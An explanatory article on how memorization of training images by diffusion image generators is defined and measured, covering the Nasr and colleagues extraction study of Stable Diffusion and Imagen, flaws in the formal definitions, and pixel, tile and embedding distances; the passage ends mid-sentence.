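# Eidetic memorization in generative image models: how near-copies are defined, counted and told apart from generalization

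## Image generators, training images and near-copies

An image generator is a computer program that produces pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones, its training set. Most of its output matches nothing in that set, but occasionally it reproduces a training photograph or logo so closely that a viewer would take the two for the same picture. Researchers call this memorization. Eidetic memorization is a narrower term that also depends on how many near-identical versions of the picture the training set contained, because it is less surprising for a model to reproduce a picture that occurred ten thousand times than one that occurred once. The term comes from research on language models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), applied it to images and is usually cited under the name of co-author Nicholas Carlini.

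Near-copies matter for privacy and copyright because developers gather training images from the web, and many of these images show private people or belong to someone. They also raise a scientific question, which Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, frames as one of recall or creation: is a model's output something it stored or something new?

### How a diffusion model produces an image

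Most measurements of image memorization concern diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. These models treat an image as a list of numbers. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 786,432 in all.

Training repeats one small exercise many times. The training program picks an image $x$ from the training set and a step number $t$ between 0 and some maximum $T$ (1,000 in the smaller models that Nasr and colleagues trained). It then draws a list $\varepsilon$ of random Gaussian noise, as long as the image, and mixes the two:

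$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1 at step 0, where the mixture is the clean image, to 0 at step $T$, where it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to another image.

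For example, if a pixel has value 0.8, $a_t$ is 0.64 and the noise draw is −0.5, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives 0.34 along with the other noisy pixels, and should output −0.5 for this pixel. If it outputs −0.3, the pixel adds 0.04 to the error.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture underneath, because either can be calculated from the other and the noisy image with simple arithmetic. The task is easy when there is little noise, but with a lot of noise the visible pixels no longer determine the picture, and the network has to fill in the rest using information in its parameters. The parameters may encode how pictures of this sort generally look or how one particular training picture looked, and either kind of information lowers the training error.

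To generate an image, the program starts from a list of pure random noise, $x_T$, and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, $\hat\varepsilon$, and the program removes a portion of it, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat\varepsilon\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise belongs to step $t$, $a_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ for all steps up to $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise, which is zero at the last step. The last step produces the generated image. A different random start normally leads to a different image.

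The network uses no training images when it generates a picture. Any resemblance to a particular training image must therefore come from the network's parameters, the user's prompt or coincidence. Training does push the network toward copying. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network that reached the lowest possible error on a finite training set would generate only training images.

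Captions are an optional input. A separate text encoder turns the caption into numbers, which the network receives with the noisy image at every step of training and generation. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes two refinements in modern text-to-image models. The models usually denoise a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels only at the end. They can also strengthen the caption's influence by combining the noise estimates made with and without it.

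Captions help outsiders study memorization because they can be used to prompt a model for particular training images. Stable Diffusion's training set included a portrait captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", and Nasr and colleagues got a nearly identical portrait by prompting the model with just "Ann Graham Lotz". If a model takes no captions or labels, an outsider can only generate a great many images and search them for matches.

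This literature also covers two other families of image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into an image in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from training images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as training images. An autoregressive image model produces an image one part at a time, drawing each part from a probability distribution that depends on the parts already produced. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the general autoregressive scheme.

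### Training images, held-out images and duplicates

A training set is a finite sample from a much larger population of pictures that could have been in it. Statisticians describe that population by a probability distribution, which nobody can write down. The developer wants new images from the distribution but has only the sample to learn from. Pham traces the problem of memorization entirely to this gap between the sample and the distribution. A model generalizes when it produces new images that fit the distribution, and memorizes when it reproduces images from the sample. The same model can do both, for different images.

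Held-out images come from the same source as the training images, but the developer kept them out of training. They serve as a baseline because they resemble the training images as much as any new picture from that source would. Their oldest use is to detect overfitting, in which a model's error keeps falling on training images but stalls or rises on held-out ones.

A model can pass the usual test for overfitting and still memorize individual training images, because overfitting is measured as an average. The developers of Imagen, a Google text-to-image model, reported that overfitting was not a problem, yet Nasr and colleagues extracted individual training images from it. Stable Diffusion's training set had about 160 million images, so a picture with a hundred near-identical versions makes up less than one part in a million of it. The model could reproduce that picture perfectly with little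 effect on its average error. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) points to recent work by researchers who doubt, more broadly, whether a falling error on held-out images is enough to characterize generalization in diffusion models.

Errors on individual images are much more informative than the average error. Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 very small training photographs. They compared a model's error on each image with the errors of other models trained with and without that image. At a well-chosen noise level, this comparison identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the held-out ones. So most training images leave a detectable trace in the parameters, though a trace is much weaker than a copy and may come from an image the model could never reproduce.

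The version of Stable Diffusion in that study was too small to store copies of all its training images. It had 890 million parameters, or between five and six per training image, while a single image at the size it generates contains 786,432 values. Close copies can therefore exist for only a small part of the training set, and much of the research aims to identify that part.

Near-duplicates in the training data are a large part of why image generators memorize some images. These are images that show the same picture with small differences, for instance because websites resized, cropped or recompressed it. Some are identical files, but Nasr and colleagues warn that a search for exact duplicates alone would seriously undercount them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) traces the duplicates in large datasets to imperfect cleaning and the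 merging of different sources, and notes that models memorize them disproportionately. Small, widely used datasets such as CIFAR-10 have them too. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found pictures that occur more than 50 times in CIFAR-10, and when Nasr and colleagues ran a duplicate-finding tool over its 50,000 training images, it removed 5,275.

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) separates the effect of repetition from the effect of merely being in the training set. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of the images repeated, some only twice and others up to 800 times. They then gave images a score that is higher the less an image drifts under repeated denoising. The median score was nearly the same for held-out images (0.137) and training images that occurred once (0.142), while the medians for images that occurred eight times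 or more ranged from 1.04 to 1.43. In a second model, trained on the same collection without the repeats, the 64 images scored only between 0.12 and 0.27, so the higher scores came from repetition and not from anything unusual about the images. The medians don't rule out that a model memorizes a few images that occur only once.

### Measuring how close two images are

Researchers can test for copied text by checking whether a generated passage repeats, say, fifty words of a training document in order. Exact matching does not work for images, because two pictures match exactly only if hundreds of thousands of pixel values agree. Almost any handling of a picture, such as resizing it or saving it in a compressed format, changes some of those values. A generator that denoises a compressed version of an image and then decodes it will hardly ever reproduce every value of the original. An exact-match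 test would therefore miss even a generated portrait that nobody could tell from the original photograph.

What researchers need instead is a distance, a number that grows as two images become more different. The standard choice, and the one Nasr and colleagues use, is the Euclidean distance per pixel value. (Later work also uses other distances, some of which compare content instead of pixels.) For images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ values each, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

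$$\ell(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

To measure the distance between two images, one subtracts them value by value, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Because of the averaging, the result lies between 0, for identical images, and 1, for an all-black image against an all-white one, whatever the size of the images.

In a simple example, a grey image has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A second image is slightly brighter throughout, with the values 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every pixel differs by 0.1, so the average squared difference is 0.01, and the distance, which is the square root of that average, is 0.1. A third image matches the first except in the last pixel, which is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The squared differences are now 0, 0, 0 and 0.04, which give the same average and the same distance. A faint change across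 the whole image can therefore produce the same distance as a stronger change in one corner, although a viewer might overlook the first and notice the second at once.

According to Nasr and colleagues, converting a losslessly stored image to a JPEG at quality level 50, a fairly strong compression, moves it by about 0.02 on average, which is a typical error of five levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Their best-known example, the generated portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, was 0.031 from the training photograph, or about eight levels, so it was nearly as close to the original as an ordinary compressed copy would be. By comparison, two images of independent random static, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, are about 0.41 apart.

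A generated image is a near-copy if its distance from some training image is at or below a chosen threshold. The formal definition of eidetic memorization adds a condition on how the near-copy was obtained and a limit on the number of near-duplicates.

### Stored, or only learned?

The portrait is an easy case. Its face, pose, background and lighting all match one photograph to within eight brightness levels, and that is not a coincidence. Other small distances are much weaker evidence of copying. Nasr and colleagues searched about a million images generated by their CIFAR-10 models for any within 0.05 of a training image, a strict threshold, and nearly all the matches were plain blue skies and green landscapes. Two unrelated photographs of a clear sky are 0.05 apart if their colours differ by 0.05 throughout, so a model that has learned to generate skies will repeatedly come that close to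 some training image.

Two images generated by Nasr and colleagues show that a smaller distance to the nearest training image does not always indicate a copy. One, an image of the sky, was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many other skies in the training set. The other was 0.07 from its nearest training image but more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. They counted the second as a copy and the first as a failed match.

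A generated image can be far from every training image in pixel distance and still show that the model has retained a lot about its subject. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognizable one whose four nearest training images were each more than 0.3 away, which makes it a new image by the pixel measure. The model had plainly retained a great deal about Obama's face, presumably from many photographs of him, without reproducing any single one.

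Measuring memorization requires distinguishing generated images that closely match a training image because the model stored that image from those that match it only because the model learned what such images look like.

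## The definition and its first use on Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues try to distinguish memorization from generalization with two numbers. The threshold δ is the maximum distance allowed between a generated image and the training image it supposedly copies, and the duplicate count k is the maximum number of near-identical versions of that image the training set may contain.

### Extraction and eidetic memorization

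Take an image $x$ and a trained diffusion model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The image is $(\ell,\delta)$-extractable if some efficient algorithm $A$, which does not get $x$ as an input, can use the model to produce an image $\hat x = A(f_\theta)$ with

$$\ell(x,\hat x)\le\delta$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance and $\delta$ the threshold. The algorithm can be any procedure that uses the model, such as a program that sends it prompts, collects the pictures and picks one. Nasr and colleagues do not give a numerical limit for "efficient". In computer science the word usually means that running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

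Eidetic memorization adds a condition on the training set $X$. The image $x$ is $(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and

$$\left|\{\,y\in X:\ \ell(x,y)\le\delta\,\}\right|\le k$$

In words, at most $k$ training images lie within the threshold of $x$. Nasr and colleagues adapted both conditions from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which counted the documents that contain a memorized string. The name comes from eidetic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once.

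A training image is at distance 0 from itself, so it counts toward the limit of $k$. An image therefore qualifies at $k=1$ only if the training set contains no near-duplicate of it. Smaller values of $k$ are stricter, and an image that qualifies at $k=1$ also qualifies at $k=100$. Nasr and colleagues set no threshold for when memorization becomes a problem, but they consider it likely to be one when $k$ is a small fraction of the data. When $k$ is a larger fraction, memorization is less surprising but can still matter, for instance if the image is copyrighted.

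Both conditions use the same δ, and this has an odd consequence. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a lighthouse and five pictures that resemble it, at distances of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14. Every other training image is more than 0.3 away. The closest picture that some procedure gets out of the model is 0.08 from the photograph. With $k$ fixed at 4, the verdict depends on the threshold as follows:

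| Threshold δ | Extractable? | Training images within δ | Eidetic memorized at k = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | 2 | no |
| 0.10 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 0.15 | yes | 6 | no |

At a threshold of 0.05, the generated picture is too far from the photograph to count as a near-copy. At 0.10 it counts, and the photograph has three near-duplicates besides itself, which is within the limit. At 0.15 the picture still counts, but two more training images also count as near-duplicates of the photograph, which puts their number over the limit.

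The general rule is easy to derive. Let $e$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest image that the procedure produces, and let $r_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th closest training image, counting $x$ itself as the closest, so that $r_1=0$. Then $x$ is eidetic memorized exactly when

$$e\le\delta<r_{k+1}$$

For the lighthouse and $k=4$, this range runs from 0.08 up to, but not including, 0.12. For $k=2$, no threshold makes the photograph eidetic memorized, because the third-closest training image is 0.06 away, closer than the best copy. So as δ increases, the number of extractable images never falls, but the number of eidetic memorized images can rise and then fall, which means a count of eidetic memorized images is hard to interpret without both δ and $k$.

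### Two gaps in the wording

Read literally, the definition of extraction makes every image extractable from every model, even an untrained one. It requires only that a suitable algorithm exist and that the algorithm not receive $x$ as an input. For any image, there is a program that contains the image in its own code and outputs it without using the model. This program meets both conditions, and its output is at a distance of 0 from $x$.

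Cryptographers face the same problem with hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different texts with the same string. But there are more texts than strings, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that "no efficient algorithm finds a collision" is therefore false of every such function. People mean that nobody knows such an algorithm. Rogaway proposes stating theorems about explicitly given procedures rather than about whether an algorithm exists. The problem is, if anything, worse for images, because anyone with access to a public training set can actually write the program that prints a training picture.

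The same remedy works here. A researcher first specifies the procedure, then asks which images it recovers. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition for language models. Every claim of extraction refers to a fixed model, sampling method, rule for choosing prompts, and set of rules for scoring and judging the output.

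Nasr and colleagues used a single generate-and-filter procedure for every image in their own experiments, although their definition does not require this. The procedure takes a model and a list of training captions, generates many pictures for each caption, and flags the caption if nearly the same picture appears repeatedly. It has no access to the training images, which the researchers use only afterwards to check the flagged pictures. If a flagged picture matches a particular photograph in pose, background and lighting, the procedure cannot have supplied those details, because it contains no pictures. The researchers tuned the number of repeats that triggers a flag by hand, but a single number cannot contain the details of a photograph.

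The captions are a more serious complication, because a caption gives the algorithm some information about its picture, and the definition does not say how much information about $x$ the algorithm may receive. This hardly weakens the result, since a caption such as "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" contains far too little information to determine the contents of a portrait. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes an attack that supplies much more. The researchers gave autoregressive models part of a training image, let them complete it, and recovered up to 698 training images from 5,000 generations, using the same kind of threshold to decide what counts as a copy. They contrast this with the 175 million generations in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the autoregressive models were given part of each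 image. Nasr and colleagues treat recovery from a partial image as a separate and weaker kind of attack, which they call data reconstruction.

With the procedure fixed, "extractable" means only extractable by that procedure. The model may still generate an image that the procedure misses if given another prompt or more attempts.

The other gap is that the formal definition doesn't require $x$ to be a training image, and "at most $k$" near-duplicates includes zero. Suppose a photographer takes a new picture tomorrow, and a model trained years ago happens to have generated an image within δ of it. If no training image is that close, the new picture has 0 near-duplicates and counts as eidetic memorized for every $k$, even the smallest, although the model could not have memorized it.

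Nasr and colleagues clearly did not intend this, since elsewhere they describe the goal of extraction as recovering an image from the training set. The natural fix is to require that $x$ belongs to $X$. The minimum number of near-duplicates is then 1, the image itself, which counts as its own near-duplicate. Cooper and colleagues explicitly state the principle for language models, saying that a model can only memorize content that was in its training data, near-duplicates included.

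*SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham et al., 2025) gives a simpler definition that closes both gaps. A training image $x$ is $(\ell,\delta)$-eidetically memorized if the model returns a generation $\hat x_0$ with $\ell(\hat x_0,x)\le\delta$. This requires $x$ to be a training image and $\hat x_0$ to come from the model, which rules out the program with the answer in its code. The definition still does not specify how many images the model may generate before one concludes that it does not return $x$.

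It also drops $k$, which was the reason for the word "eidetic". Under this definition, a logo that occurs ten thousand times in the training set is as eidetically memorized as a snapshot that occurs once. Kriplani and colleagues also use "eidetic metric" for the number of distances below δ across a model's generations. If a model returns the same photograph 40 times, this metric can reach 40 even though only one training image is memorized. Figures for "eidetic memorization" in two papers may therefore measure different things.

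### Extracting images from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues first ran their procedure on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public, so that they could check every match. Trying all 160 million captions would have taken far too much computation, so they concentrated on images with many near-duplicates, which earlier work had found to be orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized.

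Finding these images by comparing every pair of training images pixel by pixel would have taken about 13 quadrillion comparisons. The researchers instead used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into a vector of 512 numbers. They treated two images as near-duplicates if their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This reduced the computation for each comparison by a factor of more than 1,500.

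They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total. To save time, they used a sampler with fewer, larger denoising steps, which was about ten times faster but produced somewhat worse pictures.

The filter relies on a model normally producing a different picture from each random start. If many starts lead to almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. Nasr and colleagues flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were near-identical to one another, using a distance that compares pictures tile by tile. They sorted the flagged groups by how similar their pictures were, then compared the pictures with the training images using the plain distance.

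At a distance threshold of 0.15, the procedure extracted 94 training images, and the researchers confirmed by eye that all 94 were near-copies. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures, they also found 13 more that they judged to be near-copies even though the distance was above 0.15. The January 2023 preprint gives the total as 109 instead of 107, an error that Nasr and colleagues corrected in the version published that August. Some later accounts may still give the wrong total.

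The 13 extra images are copies that the researchers recognized but the formal definition excluded, so at this threshold the definition missed about one in eight of the recognized copies. The filter also flagged some pictures that were not copies, because generated pictures can resemble one another without matching any training image. Even so, the 50 highest-ranked images included no false positives, and when the researchers flagged enough pictures to recover all the memorized images, more than half of those flagged were real copies.

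Most of the extracted images (58%) were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Another 17% were products for sale, 14% were logos or posters, and the rest were other art or graphics. About 35% of the images had an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no such notice but may fall under the general copyright terms of their source website.

The procedure found 94 near-copies from 350,000 captions, or about one in 3,700. This rate is not an estimate of how much of its training set Stable Diffusion memorized. It is probably much higher than the rate for typical captions, because the captions belonged to the most duplicated images. But the procedure could also miss memorized images, since it could only catch pictures that came back at least ten times in 500 attempts. The result shows that near-copies exist and that an outsider with the right captions can find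 them, but it gives only a lower bound on their number.

### How many duplicates the extracted images had

To count the near-duplicates of each extracted image, Nasr and colleagues compared it with all 160 million training images, this time comparing pixels. They also had to try different alignments, because the training program had cropped a random square from every non-square picture.

They set δ to 0.1 for this count and found that this threshold detected almost all small alterations, such as JPEG compression and slight changes in brightness or contrast, with very few false positives. But they had used 0.15 to decide which images were extracted, and the definition has only one δ, so strictly speaking the result doesn't measure $(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetic memorization at any single threshold. Using 0.1 for both steps would have removed every extracted image with a distance between 0.1 and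 0.15, while using 0.15 for both could have raised, but not lowered, the number of near-duplicates per image. The looser threshold for extraction and the stricter one for counting duplicates therefore both make memorization at a low $k$ easier to find.

Still, there is a good case for two thresholds, which would add only one symbol to the definition. How close a copy must be is a separate question from whether two training images show the same picture. If the threshold for duplicates stays fixed, loosening the threshold for copies can only add memorized images, so the reversal in the lighthouse example disappears. With 0.15 for copies and 0.1 for duplicates, the lighthouse photograph is extractable and has four training images within the duplicate threshold, so it counts as memorized at $k=4$.

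Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates, and some had more than 1,000. Nasr and colleagues found little eidetic memorization below $k=100$. They caution that this does not mean a model needs 100 copies, because they deliberately searched among heavily duplicated images. To measure how strongly duplication affects memorization, one would also need to know how many of the 350,000 images had 100, 300 or 1,000 near-duplicates, and what share of each group the procedure extracted.

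Experiments that change the number of duplicates provide better evidence. The researchers who repeated 64 chosen images in CIFAR-10 found that repetition itself raised those images' memorization scores. Nasr and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model after removing near-duplicates. They extracted 986 training images from about a million generations, compared with 1,280 before, a drop of 23%. So duplication contributed to memorization in this small model, but most of the memorized images did not depend on it. Nasr and colleagues expected a much larger effect in models such as Stable Diffusion, where they saw a stronger link between duplication and extraction.

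Webster's follow-up study, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), partly supports this. Webster searched the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images and compared the first version of Stable Diffusion with the second, whose developers had removed near-duplicates before training. Webster sorted the copies into three kinds. An exact copy matches the training image paired with the caption. A retrieved copy matches a different training image, which Webster found by searching the dataset. A template copy matches a training image except in one region, as when a product photograph is reproduced with a carpet of a different colour.

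| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact | Template | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |

Exact copies almost vanished in the second version. The paper's text reports none, although its results table lists four. The two versions differ in more than their duplicates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but the drop is what one would expect if repetition caused most of the exact copies.

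Template copies fell by only about half, and they expose a weakness in $k$. Online shops often publish the same room many times with a different carpet in each picture. The changed carpet can push two such pictures more than δ apart, so each has few near-duplicates by the plain distance, even though the rest of the room appears many times in the training data. Webster found that template copies had relatively few duplicates in the ordinary sense and suggests that they would have many if one ignored the region that varies. A low $k$ therefore does not prove that the picture's content was rare in training. $k$ can also be too high for an image such as a plain blue sky, which lies close to many unrelated skies.

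Many duplicates do not guarantee memorization either. Most of the 350,000 images that Nasr and colleagues tried were never extracted, although all of them had near-duplicates. Webster found that near-duplicates shared the same caption more often for images that models copy than for duplicated images that they don't. This makes sense for a model that learns to produce pictures from captions. If a picture appears a hundred times under one caption, the model is trained a hundred times to produce that picture from that caption. A hundred different captions would spread that training out.

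The meaning of $k$ also depends on the size of the training set. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) needed a model that would reliably memorize some images, and used one trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 extra copies of each of 100 images. Each of these images, counted with its copies, made up nearly one in a thousand of the training images, whereas an image with 100 near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training set made up less than one in a million. An absolute limit such as $k=50$ is therefore a much weaker restriction on a small dataset than on a large one.

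It is not obvious which training set to count near-duplicates in. Nasr and colleagues searched 160 million images. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the developers at CompVis, training began on LAION-2B-en, roughly two billion web images with English captions, and then moved to smaller, higher-quality selections. An image with 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million may have had more in the earlier, larger collection. CompVis also acknowledge that they took no additional steps to remove duplicates and observed some memorization of duplicated images.

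### Imagen, and images that occur only once

Nasr and colleagues then applied the same procedure to Imagen, a non-public model with 2 billion parameters, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. To limit computation, they used only the captions of the 1,000 most duplicated training images. They identified 23 of these images as memorized, or 2.3%. This rate is about 85 times that of Stable Diffusion, for which they identified 94 out of 350,000, or 0.027%. They take the difference as clear evidence that memorization depends on model size, training time and dataset size.

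The two rates do not support that comparison, because the researchers tried only the 1,000 captions ranked highest by duplication for Imagen but the top 350,000 for Stable Diffusion. Images further down the ranking have far fewer near-duplicates and are less likely to be memorized, so their captions add a great deal to the denominator and probably little to the number of copies. The published totals do not show where in the ranking Stable Diffusion's 94 extracted images fell. If all of them had come from the top 1,000, its rate there would have been 9.4%, four times Imagen's. If they had been spread evenly over the 350,000, the top 1,000 would most likely have contained none.

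A fair comparison would need at least Stable Diffusion's rate for its own 1,000 most duplicated captions. Even then, the thousandth most duplicated image may have many more copies in one dataset than in the other, so it would be better to compare images with similar numbers of near-duplicates.

Nasr and colleagues also looked for memorized images among those with few copies in the training set. They consider these the more worrying case for privacy, since a private photograph is unlikely to occur a hundred times. They focused on outliers, images unlike the rest of the training set, because searching at random would have been hopeless. To find them, they measured each image's average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, again using CLIP embeddings, and tried to extract the images with the highest averages.

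Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training set. Each of the three appeared only once in that set, so they are eidetic memorized images in the strictest sense, with $k=1$. Large models can therefore memorize images that are not repeated in their training sets. The same method extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion, even after the researchers had tried its 10,000 most unusual training images.

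This comparison is fairer than the one for duplicated images, because Stable Diffusion's 10,000 outliers include its top 500. Among the top 500 outliers for each model, Imagen reproduced three and Stable Diffusion reproduced none. Such small counts are weak evidence of a difference. If both models were equally likely to reproduce an outlier, all three copies would still come from Imagen about one time in eight. The other 9,500 attempts on Stable Diffusion add some evidence, but those images were less unusual and so perhaps harder to extract.

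A model usually trains several times even on an image that occurs only once in the dataset ($k=1$), because training usually makes several passes through the dataset. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, reports 2.5 million training steps with 2,048 images each, or about 5.1 billion images in all, counting repeats. The training set had about 860 million captioned images, so the model trained on each of them about six times on average.

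Nasr and colleagues suggest that Imagen might memorize more than Stable Diffusion because it has a higher capacity, trained for more steps and used a smaller dataset. Its capacity was higher, and the training steps that CompVis list for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion add up to about 1.2 million, less than half of Imagen's. But Imagen's dataset of 860 million images is more than five times as large as the 160 million that Nasr and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion. It was smaller only if Stable Diffusion's dataset includes the two billion images from its first stage of training. In that case, the near-duplicates of the 94 extracted images were counted in less than a tenth of Stable Diffusion's training data.

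## Pixels, tiles and embeddings: which distance is used

The definition of eidetic memorization works with any distance ℓ, but the choice of ℓ determines which copies a search can find, because every distance ignores some differences between pictures and exaggerates others. The counts for Stable Diffusion and Imagen would have been different with another distance.

### Pixel distance

Plain pixel distance compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so it is very sensitive to small shifts. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each 16 pixels wide, moves one pixel sideways, one column in 16 changes colour and the distance is √(1/16) = 0.25. A viewer would hardly notice the shift, but 0.25 is well above the 0.15 that Nasr and colleagues allowed for a copy. Most photographs have fewer sharp edges, so a shift changes the distance less, but a slightly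 different crop still moves every edge. Webster reports that a pixel-based check missed generated images that were clearly copies on inspection, because their crop or scale was slightly different.

Pixel distance can also be misleadingly small. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. For memorization research, plain backgrounds are a bigger problem. If a shop photographs a watch and a ring on the same grey background, most of the pixels in the two pictures match, and averaging the pixel differences hides the difference between the objects.

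### Tiles

Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the 500 pictures generated for each caption with one another. Many pictures had a small distance only because they shared something like a grey background. The researchers therefore changed the calculation:

1. Cut each 512-by-512 image into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, without overlap.
2. Calculate the pixel distance between each tile and the corresponding tile of the other image.
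3. Take the largest of the 16 results as the distance between the two images.

Suppose the watch and the ring each fit inside the same tile, where the two pictures are 0.4 apart, and the other 15 tiles are identical. The plain distance is √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, so the pair would count as a copy at a threshold of 0.15. The tile distance is 0.4, which is above that threshold. The tile distance is small only if every tile matches closely, so a shared background is not enough to make two pictures count as copies.

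The two distances are closely related. If $d_1,\dots,d_{16}$ are the tile distances and $D$ is the plain distance, then $D^2$ is the average of the squared tile distances, and so

$$D\le\max_i d_i\le 4D$$

The tile distance equals the plain distance when the differences are spread evenly over the image, and is four times as large when they all fall in one tile. Switching to the tile distance at the same threshold can therefore only remove matches.

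Comparing images tile by tile does not help when a copy is shifted or when pictures are plain all over. Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked them by a tile-based distance that also took other nearby training images into account. The ten closest matches were still false positives, mostly blurry pictures of nearly a single colour.

The tile distance also rejects template copies, such as a showroom photograph reproduced with a different carpet, because the carpet fills some of the tiles and the distance depends entirely on the tile that matches worst. To find these copies, Webster retrieved the most similar training images, masked the region that varies, and measured pixel distance on the rest.

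### Embeddings and SSCD

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an image. Researchers compare two images $a$ and $b$ by comparing their embeddings $E(a)$ and $E(b)$, usually with the cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{E(a)\cdot E(b)}{\lVert E(a)\rVert\,\lVert E(b)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity $s$ equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A higher value means a closer match, so one can use $1-s$ where the definition requires a distance.

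A network's training determines which images it places close together. Because CLIP was trained with captions, it tends to place two different photographs of red sofas near each other. A search for copies needs an embedding that separates those two photographs but still places each one near a cropped version of itself.

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built such an embedding, called SSCD, to help online platforms recognize images that moderators had already reviewed. They regard two images as copies if both come from the same two-dimensional source image. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each image by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, compressing it, or adding text or emoji. For a version $i$ and its partner $j$, the training minimizes

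$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, $k$ runs over all the other versions in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.05. The expression is small when the partner is much more similar to $i$ than anything else is. A second term pushes each vector away from its nearest neighbour among versions of other images, which spreads the vectors out and separates copies more clearly from pictures that merely look alike.

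SSCD has become the usual measure for copies that don't match pixel by pixel. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026), for example, scores memorization by the SSCD similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image.

The same paper uses another network-based measure, LPIPS, to check how varied a model's images are. Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to two images at each position and in several layers. LPIPS can weight these responses to fit human judgments, which the researchers collected by showing people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. Before any weighting, networks trained to classify images matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for pixel distance and 74% for agreement among people. LPIPS is therefore a better guide than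 pixel distance to how similar two patches look, but it is not trained to recognize cropped or flipped copies.

### Copied objects in Stable Diffusion

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) searched for copied objects rather than copied whole images. They say a generated image replicates content if an object in its foreground or background appears identically in a training image, ignoring minor changes such as those developers routinely make to training images.

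An embedding that is good at recognizing a subject can be poor at recognizing a copy. To choose a measure, one study tested ten embeddings on ten collections of images with known matches. In one collection, a diffusion model had redrawn half of each photograph. SSCD scored 99.9 out of 100 there for ranking the right matches first, and CLIP scored 47.5. CLIP did better at finding other pictures of the same building among photographs of Paris landmarks, with 68.9 against SSCD's 45.8.

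Somepalli and colleagues also identified a problem that affects any ordinary distance. Suppose a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. A search for copied objects should place the generated picture close to both photographs. But an ordinary distance obeys the triangle inequality:

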